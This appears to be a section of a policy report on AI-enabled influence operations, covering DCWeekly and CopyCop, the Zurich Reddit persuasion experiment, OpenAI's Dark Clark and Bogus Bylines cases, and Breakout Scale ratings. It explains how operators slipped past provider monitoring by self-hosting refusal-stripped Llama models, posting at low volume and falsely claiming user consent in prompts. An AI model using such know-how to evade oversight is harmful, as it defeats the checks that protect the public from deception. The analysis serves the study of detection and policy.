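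A ban from Claude would stop the accounts from choosing and writing replies, but an operator that keeps the persona records on its own machines can connect them to another model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some actors had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement caused too much friction. The replacement may do the job worse, but that matters less if the job doesn't need a good model.

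Providers could investigate that directly, because they can see which of their models an operator used and when it switched to a newer one. If real users began answering the personas more often after a switch, the low ratings of operations that used older models would be a poor guide to operations that use the next one. If nothing changed, there would be more reason to think that distribution is still the main limit even when a model runs the accounts. No provider seems to have published this comparison.

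## Campaigns that model providers did not catch

A provider can compare its models in this way only for operations it has found. Its reports can't show how many it missed, so evidence about those has to come from campaigns that others exposed. Researchers and reporters have documented two such campaigns in unusual detail: a Russian propaganda network that later began running its own models, and a university experiment on Reddit that became public because the experimenters disclosed it.

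### DCWeekly's switch to AI

DCWeekly was a Russian website posing as an American news outlet, part of a network that researchers call CopyCop or Storm-1516. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the site in December 2023. Most of its articles served to disguise a dozen or so invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One was that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated.

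Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, dated the site's switch to AI to 20 September 2023. They had collected nearly every post before the exposure, and they studied the 22,889 articles from April to November. Before the switch, the site copied its stories almost word for word from a few other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From 20 September the wording was new, and searches for phrases from the articles found nothing. But many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story that Fox News or a Russian state outlet had published that day. One of the first also included a note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. (Models are often wrong about which version they are, but OpenAI was probably the supplier.)

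Other leftover notes showed that the operators had instructed the model to be cynical about NATO and the US government and to favor Donald Trump and the Republicans. They also had the model score news stories for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to rewrite.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day. Its output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect. They couldn't rule out that something else in the operation, such as its staff, had changed at the same time.

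To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model that estimates what share of an article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of those shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article mixes in more. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose when they ran the model with every other number of topics they tried.

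This measure of breadth is odd because it captures the mix of topics within each article, so a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth. The operators had previously depended on sites that already wrote what they wanted, but rewriting let them take a story from a mainstream outlet and add the slant, or translate one from Russian. The emphasis also changed. A classifier's average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the wars in Ukraine and Israel didn't account for the whole increase.

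### Whether the AI articles persuaded people

Wack and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Each participant saw material from one period, then rated on five-point scales how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and participants found the site about equally credible in both periods. Most of the older articles were copied from other outlets, so the study in effect compared AI rewrites with the work of human partisan writers. The AI rewrites were roughly as persuasive, and the site produced more than twice as many articles with AI.

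Survey participants were paid to read an article and gave their opinions immediately afterward, so the survey can't show how many people read the site on their own or whether the participants' opinions lasted.

### A probable miss by OpenAI

If the leftover note was accurate, OpenAI received these requests for at least ten weeks. The political instructions were explicit and accompanied many articles, so anyone who had reviewed the account would probably have understood its purpose. There is no public sign that anyone did. Clemson's researchers worked it out from the published site, without access to the prompts.

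OpenAI may have closed the account without saying so. It hadn't yet published any reports on influence operations, and the five operations in its first report didn't include DCWeekly. So OpenAI probably missed it, but this kind of investigation was new at the time. A provider with today's tools might catch the same operator quickly if the operator was still using its service.

### CopyCop's own servers

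By 2025 the CopyCop network had very likely stopped relying on commercial model providers. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, attributes the network's websites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. A Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, very likely supported him, and the GRU reportedly helped pay for servers to run language models.

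The evidence for those models came from several places:

- A server linked to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a program people use to chat with models they host themselves.
- A script that Dougan showed on French television called Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine.
- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama.
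- In February 2025 one of the sites published a model's remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023.

Recorded Future's best guess was that the model was one of two versions of Llama 3 that third parties had modified to refuse less. Both have eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The exact model is uncertain because Meta gives March 2023 as the original's knowledge cutoff. But the evidence that the model was self-hosted doesn't depend on which one it was, and Dougan himself said that it was self-hosted.

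It's unclear whether a ban contributed to the move. At the round table, Dougan complained that no model was very good at amplifying Russian news and said models needed training without Western bias. He seems to have cared more about what the commercial models would write than about losing access to them. The network was also already leaving Western services. Recorded Future (2024) had found it using open-source software to measure its web traffic and hosting its own video platform.

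Modifications that stop a model from refusing can also make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's sites published several failed outputs from the model it ran itself. One described the source text as a confusing mixture of ideas and included a request for more context. These mistakes made the sites easier to recognize, but the network kept growing. In May 2024 it registered 120 websites in three days, according to Recorded Future. In the first nine months of 2025 it added about 300, including its first in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

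Recorded Future found that CopyCop's stories routinely reached Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale and had previously reached Category Five. OpenAI and Anthropic rated most of the operations in their own reports lower. Recorded Future may rate more generously than they do, but a record built only from providers' reports would still leave out one of the most successful networks.

The models don't seem to be the reason for that success. In June 2024 CopyCop's new AI-generated articles were getting little or no attention on social media, and humans probably wrote the stories that targeted particular politicians. A year later, only six of 35 new American-themed sites had carried stories the network made up or had appeared on social media. The rest republished rewritten news. The content that spread was deepfakes and forged documents, which pro-Russian influencers shared. The language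 model made the sites hosting them look like newspapers, and a small, unreliable model was good enough for that.

### The Zurich experiment

r/changemyview is a forum on Reddit with about 3.8 million members, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. They described the work in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

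For each post, a program first checked that the models knew enough to answer it. The models then wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account published the winning reply, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers say they reviewed every comment before posting. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B.

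| Condition | What the model received | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalized | The post, plus the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model inferred them from the author's history | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
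| Human baseline | Not applicable | 3% | 2–3% |

Personalization made no clear difference, and fine-tuning on successful comments roughly halved the rate. The gap between the AI and human replies is striking, but it is also the least certain result.

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but the human baseline came from ordinary users' replies, including careless ones. The AI accounts also lied about who they were. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they posed as a survivor of statutory rape and as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. A human who made up suitable experiences might also have earned more deltas. Some of the effect could therefore come from the lies rather than skillful argument, although a real influence operation would lie too.

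The researchers also analyzed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they replied to, because they excluded those that were later deleted. They didn't show that the deleted posts would have had similar results. The Decoder counted 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%, but that isn't a fair success rate because one discussion could contain several comments. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a critique from the University of Melbourne, adds that the study didn't control for bots and trolls among the other users. Users also give up nothing by awarding a delta, and nobody checked whether those who did still held their new opinion a week later.

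These results will probably never go through peer review. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the experiment became public, the moderators quoted the university as saying that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the findings were too important to suppress. The researchers then decided not to publish, and according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they permanently stopped using the data. The rates are best treated as a claim from an unpublished draft, consistent with models being persuasive on a live forum but not enough to establish how persuasive.

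### Who noticed the accounts

The evidence on detection is stronger, because it depends much less on the disputed analysis. In March 2025 the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators to disclose the experiment, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. The moderators hadn't known about it until then, and they told their members in late April. The researchers reported that no user had raised a concern that AI might have written the comments.

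Reddit did shadow-ban 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers tried to launch, all within two weeks, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else. The other 13 accounts stayed active for months and wrote most or all of the roughly 1,700 comments that the moderators counted.

Reddit's two statements seem to conflict. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, which fits the figure of 21 out of 34. But Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company hadn't known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Both statements can be true if Reddit's systems flagged the accounts one by one as inauthentic and nobody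 connected them. Reddit would then have filtered spam well without discovering the operation. An investigator who had asked why 21 new accounts were behaving alike might have found the other 13.

There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic noticed the campaign, although both companies' models were writing replies for it. Reading the prompts might not have helped them much, because prompts are much less useful to a provider when the operator lies in them. The prompt for profiling users asked the model to infer a person's race and politics from their posting history, which ought to attract attention. But it also falsely said that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so a reviewer would have taken it for a university study with consenting volunteers.

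The experiment also lacked most of the clues that usually start an investigation, and a careful propagandist could avoid leaving them too. No known group was behind it, so other companies had no one to warn about. A person checked each comment, so stray chatbot text was unlikely to be posted. The 13 accounts together wrote only 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that gets about 7,000. Even with 16 drafts for each of the 1,061 posts, the models produced only about 17,000 drafts in four months.

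### Why these cases can't give a miss rate

The miss rates in the Zurich case are of little use for estimating how many operations go unnoticed. Reddit missed 13 of 34 accounts, or 38%, and the model providers apparently missed the only operation in the test.

The 34 accounts weren't independent tests, because the same people ran them in much the same way. Nobody has explained why 13 of them weren't banned. The researchers may have learned what triggered the bans. If so, those 13 accounts lasted more because the researchers had practice than because Reddit's filters were weak.

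The experiment tested the providers only once. Even if OpenAI definitely missed it, and it were a random draw from all influence operations, one miss in one trial would give a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of about 2.5% to 100%, which is nearly useless. Twenty misses in twenty trials would raise the lower end to about 83%. The experiment also wasn't a random draw, because the academics who ran it planned from the start to reveal themselves, which most operators never do. DCWeekly doesn't improve the estimate. It is known as a probable miss only because somebody else found it, and a collection of known misses can't show how many operations the providers caught.

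It's also unclear whether the providers failed to detect the experiment. Somebody at OpenAI might have looked at the account, believed the statement about consent and taken no action. That would be an error of judgment, which better monitoring software wouldn't fix.

A provider could measure its miss rate by hiring outside teams to run, say, 20 fictional influence operations through ordinary accounts, without telling its investigators, and then counting how many the investigators found and how long they took. The teams wouldn't have to deceive anyone on a real forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview data. The provider's test would leave out tips from other companies and traces on the open web, so it would underestimate what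 investigators can do with outside help. But it would show how much they can find from prompts alone, which no published case can show.

### Open-weight models limit both policies

Better monitoring would help with an operator like DCWeekly in 2023 or the Zurich team, but not with CopyCop as it works now, because Meta has no prompts to read and no account to close. Other defenses still work. Social media companies can act on how accounts behave, and Recorded Future found the new websites largely through their shared servers and registration details. AI companies can also stop their chatbots from repeating the network's articles, which matters because Dougan has said he wants to influence what chatbots say. But these measures only deal with what an operation publishes, and the operator can keep using the model.

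A capability threshold has a similar gap, because it binds only the developers who adopt it, and only until they release the weights. A threshold at Meta would probably have made no difference to CopyCop, because no sensible persuasion test would block a model that small and clumsy.

The two policies differ more for a future open-weight model that is very persuasive. A company that hosts its own model can at least try to replace testing with enforcement, because it can still monitor and ban users or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up those options at release, and anyone with a copy can keep it. Testing before release is then the developer's last chance to prevent misuse, so replacing it with enforcement makes no sense. The test would also have to cover versions that others might produce later, including ones with the refusals removed, as OpenAI planned to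 do for its own models in 2023.

How much this matters today depends on how many operators run their own models, which is hard to count. OpenAI and Anthropic reported signs of it in 2026, such as Chinese teams said to run models locally, but their reports don't show what share of operators do so, because a provider sees only operators who have used its service at least once. A fair count would start with operations found by other means, such as the networks Meta lists, and then identify the model behind each one. Identifying the model behind CopyCop took leaked text, an exposed login page and an operator who showed his code on television.

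## Russian and Iranian false fronts, and the race to catch operations early

For enforcement to replace gating, a provider has to catch an operation before it does harm. Most of the operations OpenAI exposed before autumn 2026 were poor tests of this, because they had so little effect that the timing hardly mattered. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two that did have visible effects, a Russian one called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines". The operators of both hid behind people or institutions that seemed independent.

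### A think tank with real employees

The Russian front was the Social Research Center, which said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that people who appeared to be in Russia controlled the center through an invented persona, Mia Clark, and recruited people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI believes these employees did the research in good faith, not knowing they were working for a Russian operation. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman) notes that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the center, many of them original research.

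OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably ran the center and weren't just working for it or watching it, according to the article *OpenAI* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The company based this on internal reports that the operators had ChatGPT write, some of which discussed salaries and decisions to hire and fire people.

OpenAI called this the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years. But the method predates ChatGPT. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the center to a 2020 operation, linked to the Internet Research Agency, that posed as an independent news outlet.

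The operation's main target was Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and it isn't obvious how research on the Indian diaspora was supposed to hurt Ukraine. The operators may have been building a respectable name to use later, or may have wanted a respectable reason to pay people in the region.

OpenAI didn't attribute Dark Clark to a particular Russian organization. Its main clue was that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, also known as La Compania, far more often than about any other Russian organization. Politology is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late oligarch behind the Wagner mercenary group. Lautman writes that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over Prigozhin's network. But the questions are weak evidence that the operators worked for Politology, because a rival or a contractor hoping for work might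 also ask about it often.

### Forged letters and fake recordings

The visible effects came mostly from the operation's forgeries. In Peru, the operators said they had created an email address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority and used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, a Ukrainian account of OpenAI's report, adds that the emails suggested the events feature Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera for leading a drive for independence before and during the Second World War, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

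According to the operators, some schools held the events and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one had taken place. A Polish news report about the school followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting banning entry for people who professed support for Bandera.

The operators said they had used the same trick in Ecuador, using a forged email address to persuade schools to hold ceremonies swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American military contractor Blackwater. OpenAI found Ecuadorian news stories that matched this account, and a denial from the education ministry.

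They also faked recordings, including one circulated in March 2026 in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador supposedly insulted Ecuadorians. That month a popular TikTok video falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests against Bolivia's government, the operators spread a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water in La Paz. The government had to deny it. Other material concerned Ukraine's honorary consul in Panama.

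The Bolivian recording was probably the most dangerous of these. People who are already protesting might well act on news that their water supply is about to stop, and they would have little time to check it.

All of this needs some caution, because the operators asked ChatGPT for incidents they could falsely take credit for, and CNA reports that OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything in the operators' internal reports. In the Peruvian case, the school event and the Polish politician's reaction are on the public record, but the claim that a forged email caused the event comes from the operators. Their account is still believable, because a Peruvian school has little reason to choose Bandera on its own, and an Ecuadorian school has even less reason to swear loyalty to Erik Prince.

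### Whether Dark Clark was a Category Five

OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five of Nimmo's Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted that rated so high. According to CNA, OpenAI based the rating on evidence that the campaign had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The scale is slightly more demanding than that, because it requires a high-profile figure to amplify the message, and a politician can comment on a message without amplifying it.

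The Polish politician did amplify the story. He treated the school event as a real sign of support for Bandera, as the operators wanted, and used it to argue for a policy against Bandera's supporters. He presumably didn't know where the story came from, but unwitting amplification still counts on the scale.

The denials in Bolivia and Ecuador shouldn't by themselves lift an operation to Category Five. Roger Waters, Nimmo's example of a Five, lent his reputation to a false claim, whereas Bolivia's government used its authority against the recording. An official who denies a rumor does repeat it to people who hadn't heard it, much as hostile news coverage does, and Bolivia's denial is good evidence that the rumor had spread widely enough to worry somebody.

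So the rating seems right, although the clearest support for it is a single remark by a politician. The rating would still hold even if OpenAI had given the denials too much credit.

The operation also arguably fits Category Six, which requires a policy response or other concrete action. Nobody appears to have adopted the proposed entry ban, but a school holding an event because of a forged order is a concrete action, and the operators claimed to have caused several such events. A literal reading of the scale might therefore allow a Six. I think that would go against the scale's intent, since the operators used the schools to manufacture the story rather than persuading them with it.

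The single rating also covers the think tank's articles, the school letters and the recordings, which probably reached different audiences of very different sizes. The Five describes only the most successful of them.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operators pitched articles to real publications under the names of seven invented American or other Western journalists. One was Ervin B. Hoskins, a supposed American freelance writer with accounts on several social media platforms, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. A platform's transparency settings showed that at least one persona's accounts were based in Iran.

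OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. Most were about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that more appeared after the two countries went to war in 2026. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's campaign for hire but couldn't identify the firm.

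The outlets were mostly small or medium-sized, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI didn't name any of them, but reporters found some. According to KJZZ, NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British publication. That is about a fifth of the total. Another persona posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, in a community section where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

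The Middle East Monitor placement is the more impressive of the two because the operators had to get past an editor. On Daily Kos they only had to open an account, as they would on social media.

The operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of comments in English and Persian. The comments OpenAI found typically drew likes, views and replies in the single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators used a deceptive calculation that may have been meant to make these numbers look better, which a firm working for a client has an obvious reason to do.

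Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The Category Four rating is generous by Nimmo's definition, which excludes media that exist mainly online. But the gap between the ratings is informative because the same operators used the same company's models to write about much the same subject. The articles did better because the outlets already had readers, and some outlets promoted the articles on their own social media accounts.

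### What ChatGPT added

In Dark Clark, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to draft and update reports for their superiors. It also helped with some of the forged documents and audio scripts, including by matching the language and institutional style of a particular country, according to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*. OpenAI described such fakes as a minority of the workload. People in Latin America did the center's research, and the operators came up with the scheme to deceive the schools.

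Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that the Russians were using AI to do less work, as many people do, and that this helped get them caught. OpenAI learned about the think tank's payroll from reports that the operators could have written themselves. A more diligent team might have shown OpenAI only a few audio scripts, which would have made the rest of the operation much harder to discover.

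Linvill thought AI had been more valuable to the Iranians. It helped them write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he said an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. The operators gave ChatGPT English drafts, asked it to edit them to meet particular publications' requirements, and then had it write the emails to editors.

This complicates the argument that better text doesn't bring an audience. A fluent comment on X may still go unread, but fluent writing can help get an article published in an outlet that already has readers. If the editors would have rejected the unedited drafts, ChatGPT helped the operation with distribution as well as writing.

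Nobody has shown that they would have. The drafts were already in English, and small outlets that cover the Middle East may accept clumsy prose from a contributor whose views they like. In the Endless Mayfly case, before language models were available, Iranian operators had also fooled a larger outlet, Reuters. OpenAI may be able to learn something about this by comparing the number of pitches that ChatGPT drafted with the number of articles that appeared. A high acceptance rate wouldn't prove that the editing was responsible, but a very low one would suggest that fluent English didn't help much.

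### The Burke Institute's cheaper front

The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed on 25 August 2026, was a less convincing front than the Social Research Center, which paid people to do research. The institute mostly copied its research. Its website credited one article, copied from the Migration Policy Institute, to a woman who is actually an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site also claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the list included at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

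Copying takes little effort, but anyone can detect it by searching for the original. Research by real employees can't be traced this way, which may be one reason to hire them.

The Burke operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but they were less careful with text from other sources. An article on the website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. On Telegram, a channel posing as an American outlet made a garbled promise of "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

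Typical posts got few views, and OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It considered the institute more important for the infrastructure its operators had built than for its audience. One user, for instance, had made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, though it couldn't tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

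If the infrastructure was the main danger, exposing the institute before it had a large audience was a success, although the operators still had a year and a half to build that infrastructure.

### How long the operations ran

| Operation | Earliest dated activity | OpenAI's report | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | Website registered in February 2025 | 25 August 2026 | About 18 months |
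| Bogus Bylines | First known article in July 2025 | 8 October 2026 | About 15 months |
| Dark Clark | Fake recording and video in Ecuador in March 2026 | 8 October 2026 | About 7 months |

These figures are rough. They start from each operation's first public trace rather than its first use of ChatGPT, and end when OpenAI published its reports, though it must have banned the accounts somewhat earlier. Dark Clark had probably been running for longer than seven months, since it takes time to hire researchers and publish 60 articles.

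The delay before publication was probably short for Bogus Bylines. The latest article OpenAI found dates from October 2026, and the report came out on October 8, so outlets were still publishing or republishing the fake journalists' work within about a week of the report. Most of the 15 months had passed before anyone outside the operation knew about it.

How much harm a slow investigation allows depends on the operation. Bogus Bylines averaged six or seven articles a month. At that rate, if OpenAI had stopped it after three months, the outlets would have run around 20 of its articles instead of nearly 100. The number would probably have been lower still, because output rose once the war began. Catching such an operation late is still worthwhile because it prevents the next month's articles.

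Dark Clark depended on a few big successes. A ban the day after the Bolivian recording came out would have done almost nothing to counter it. To stop the recording, OpenAI would have had to act when the operators asked for the script, if they used ChatGPT to write it at all. The operators mostly used the model to report on finished work, so much of what OpenAI could see was evidence of damage already done.

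The Iranian operators gave more warning because they asked for help with each article before sending it to an editor. An investigator who was already watching the accounts could have alerted the outlet before publication, which makes it more surprising that so many articles got through. But somebody would first have had to notice the accounts, and a request to polish an essay on foreign policy looks very ordinary.

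OpenAI could make its speed much easier to judge by publishing the dates of each operation's first relevant prompt, first internal alert and ban. It wouldn't have to reveal how it detects anyone. A long gap between the prompt and the alert would point to a problem with detection, while a long gap between the alert and the ban could mean a slow investigation or a deliberate decision to keep watching.

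Exposure doesn't necessarily undo the damage. The Middle East Monitor told NPR that it was reviewing its submissions process, but the fake author's posts on Daily Kos were still up when NPR published its story.

### Elections as a deadline

Speed is easier to judge around an election, because an operation exposed after the vote may already have influenced voters. The October report warned voters about the Iranian operation 26 days before the US midterms of 3 November 2026, but the operation mostly targeted opinion on the war, and American politics was a secondary subject.

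OpenAI and Anthropic both ran election centers for the midterms. By early October, Anthropic had also tightened its rules on using Claude in elections, according to Business Today. Stricter rules make it easier to justify closing an account, but they don't help anyone find it. A center could help find such accounts, mainly by having people ready to act within hours and to warn social media companies.

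In the worst cases, an operation can do its damage within hours. A version of the Bolivian recording made for an American election might feature a supposed county official announcing that polling places had closed because of a threat. Voters would only have to believe it until the evening. The useful measure of an election center is therefore the time between a suspicious prompt and a warning that a platform acts on. A large number of flagged prompts could mean that the center caught many operations early, or that its filters stopped many harmless questions about voting.

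### Whether a persuasion threshold would have stopped them

A persuasion threshold almost certainly wouldn't have stopped Dark Clark. No persuasion test would block a model's release for being able to summarize a week's work for a manager. The schools followed the instruction in the forged letters because they thought it came from their superiors, so a dull letter from the right address would probably have worked as well as a persuasive one.

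The school letters were much like the phishing emails on OpenAI's old list of persuasion tests. But any model that can write an ordinary official email in Spanish can write such letters, so, as with Stop News, a threshold low enough to stop them would have blocked nearly every useful model.

Bogus Bylines comes closer to what the threshold was meant to address. The Iranian articles were much like the op-eds OpenAI had used to illustrate its medium level, but in smaller outlets. Models at that level could be released, so OpenAI could have kept and perfectly enforced its threshold and still supplied the editing.

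A more persuasive model would not necessarily have helped these operators much. The Iranians needed articles that an editor at a small publication would accept, and their models could already write those. The Russians needed a believable email address more than eloquent writing.

The people who received the emails were best placed to prevent both operations. A school could have telephoned the education authority, and an editor could have asked for a video call with Ervin B. Hoskins before publishing him. This is the best evidence so far for OpenAI's argument that some of the problem needs solutions outside the developer. But a video call is a useful check only while it is hard to fake. If a model could impersonate Hoskins live, answer an editor's questions about his career and talk her out of her doubts, its persuasive ability would matter a great deal. The developer would be better placed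 than the editor to discover that ability first.

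## How far the rated operations reached, and who can check the ratings

Dark Clark was unusual. OpenAI has put most of the influence operations it rated in the two lowest categories of Nimmo's Breakout Scale, and people who think a persuasion threshold is unnecessary can cite that record as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the ratings describe reach correctly and whether anyone outside OpenAI can check them.

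### The tally

The table lists 22 operations with a confirmed OpenAI rating, from May 2024 to October 2026. Each appears once, even if OpenAI caught it again later. The last column covers news outlets that the operators did not run, including online-only outlets.

| Operation | Apparent origin | First reported | Category | Established media that carried its content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | May 2024 | One | None reported |
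| Doppelganger | Russia | May 2024 | Two | None reported |
| Spamouflage | China | May 2024 | Two | None reported |
| IUVM | Iran | May 2024 | Two | None reported |
| Zero Zeno | Israel | May 2024 | Two | None reported |
| Storm-2035 | Iran | August 2024 | Two; One on its return in June 2025 | None reported |
| A2Z | Unclear | October 2024 | Two | None reported |
| Rwandan election comments | Rwanda | October 2024 | Two | None reported |
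| Stop News | Russia | October 2024 | Two, lowered from Three in October 2025 | None reported |
| Sneer Review | China | June 2025 | Low Three, if the engagement was real | None reported |
| High Five | Philippines | June 2025 | Two | None reported |
| VAGue Focus | China | June 2025 | Low Two, for its public side only | None reported |
| Helgoland Bite | Russia | June 2025 | High Two | None reported |
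| Uncle Spam | China | June 2025 | Two | None reported |
| Nine-emdash Line | China | October 2025 | Two | None reported |
| Trolling Stone | Several countries, mostly Russian-speaking users | February 2026 | Low Four | Regional news sites in Argentina |
| No Bell | Russia | February 2026 | Low Four | News sites in several African countries |
| Fish Food | Russia | February 2026 | High Three | None reported |
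| Tech and Tariffs | China | June 2026 | One | None reported |
| Burke Institute | Russia | August 2026 | Low Three | None reported |
| Dark Clark | Russia | October 2026 | Five | News outlets in Latin America and Poland |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | October 2026 | Four for articles, Two for comments | About a dozen small and medium outlets |

If each of the 22 operations is counted at its highest current rating, two are in Category One, 13 in Category Two, three in Category Three, three in Category Four and one in Category Five. About two-thirds (15) are therefore in the lowest two categories. OpenAI found established media carrying the content of only four operations.

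The count is a minimum because the table leaves out "Data Center Bandwagon", a Chinese campaign from June 2026 with no published rating, and seven cases whose ratings are unconfirmed. Four of the seven come from OpenAI's October 2024 report: two spam networks called "Bet Bot" and "Corrupt Comment", an abusive-reporting campaign called "Tort Report", and a hoax about a Russian "troll". The other three are two sets of accounts from February 2025, one Chinese and one Iranian, and the Chinese "cyber special operations" of February 2026.

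Adding these eight cases to the 22 gives 30, which fits the figure of about 30 operations in coverage of the October 2026 report. The match is loose because the Iranian accounts belonged to operations already in the table. The figure is still plausible as a count of the influence cases OpenAI has described, but it is too high as a count of confirmed ratings.

Most of the missing cases probably wouldn't change the overall pattern much. The Chinese operation from February 2025 might, because mainstream outlets in Latin America published its long articles attacking the United States. OpenAI said it had not seen a Chinese actor do this in the region before. By Nimmo's definitions the operation looks like a Four, a year before the first Four in the table.

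### What the categories hide

A higher category doesn't mean a bigger audience, so the ratings are a poor guide to how many people saw an operation's content. In "Trolling Stone", the campaign to defend an alleged cult leader, the operators' Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers and single-digit engagement on posts. OpenAI still rated it above "Fish Food", whose operators wrote posts for Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. Trolling Stone got the higher rating because Argentinian news sites published some of its articles, while OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet pick up Fish Food's content. This is how the scale is meant to work.

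Fish Food also provides the best figures on where an audience comes from. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. The first account had roughly 725 times as many followers as the second, and its tweet had roughly 2,600 times as many views, so follower numbers account for most of the gap but not all. The rest might come from the wording or from X recommending popular accounts more often, but six tweets are too few to tell.

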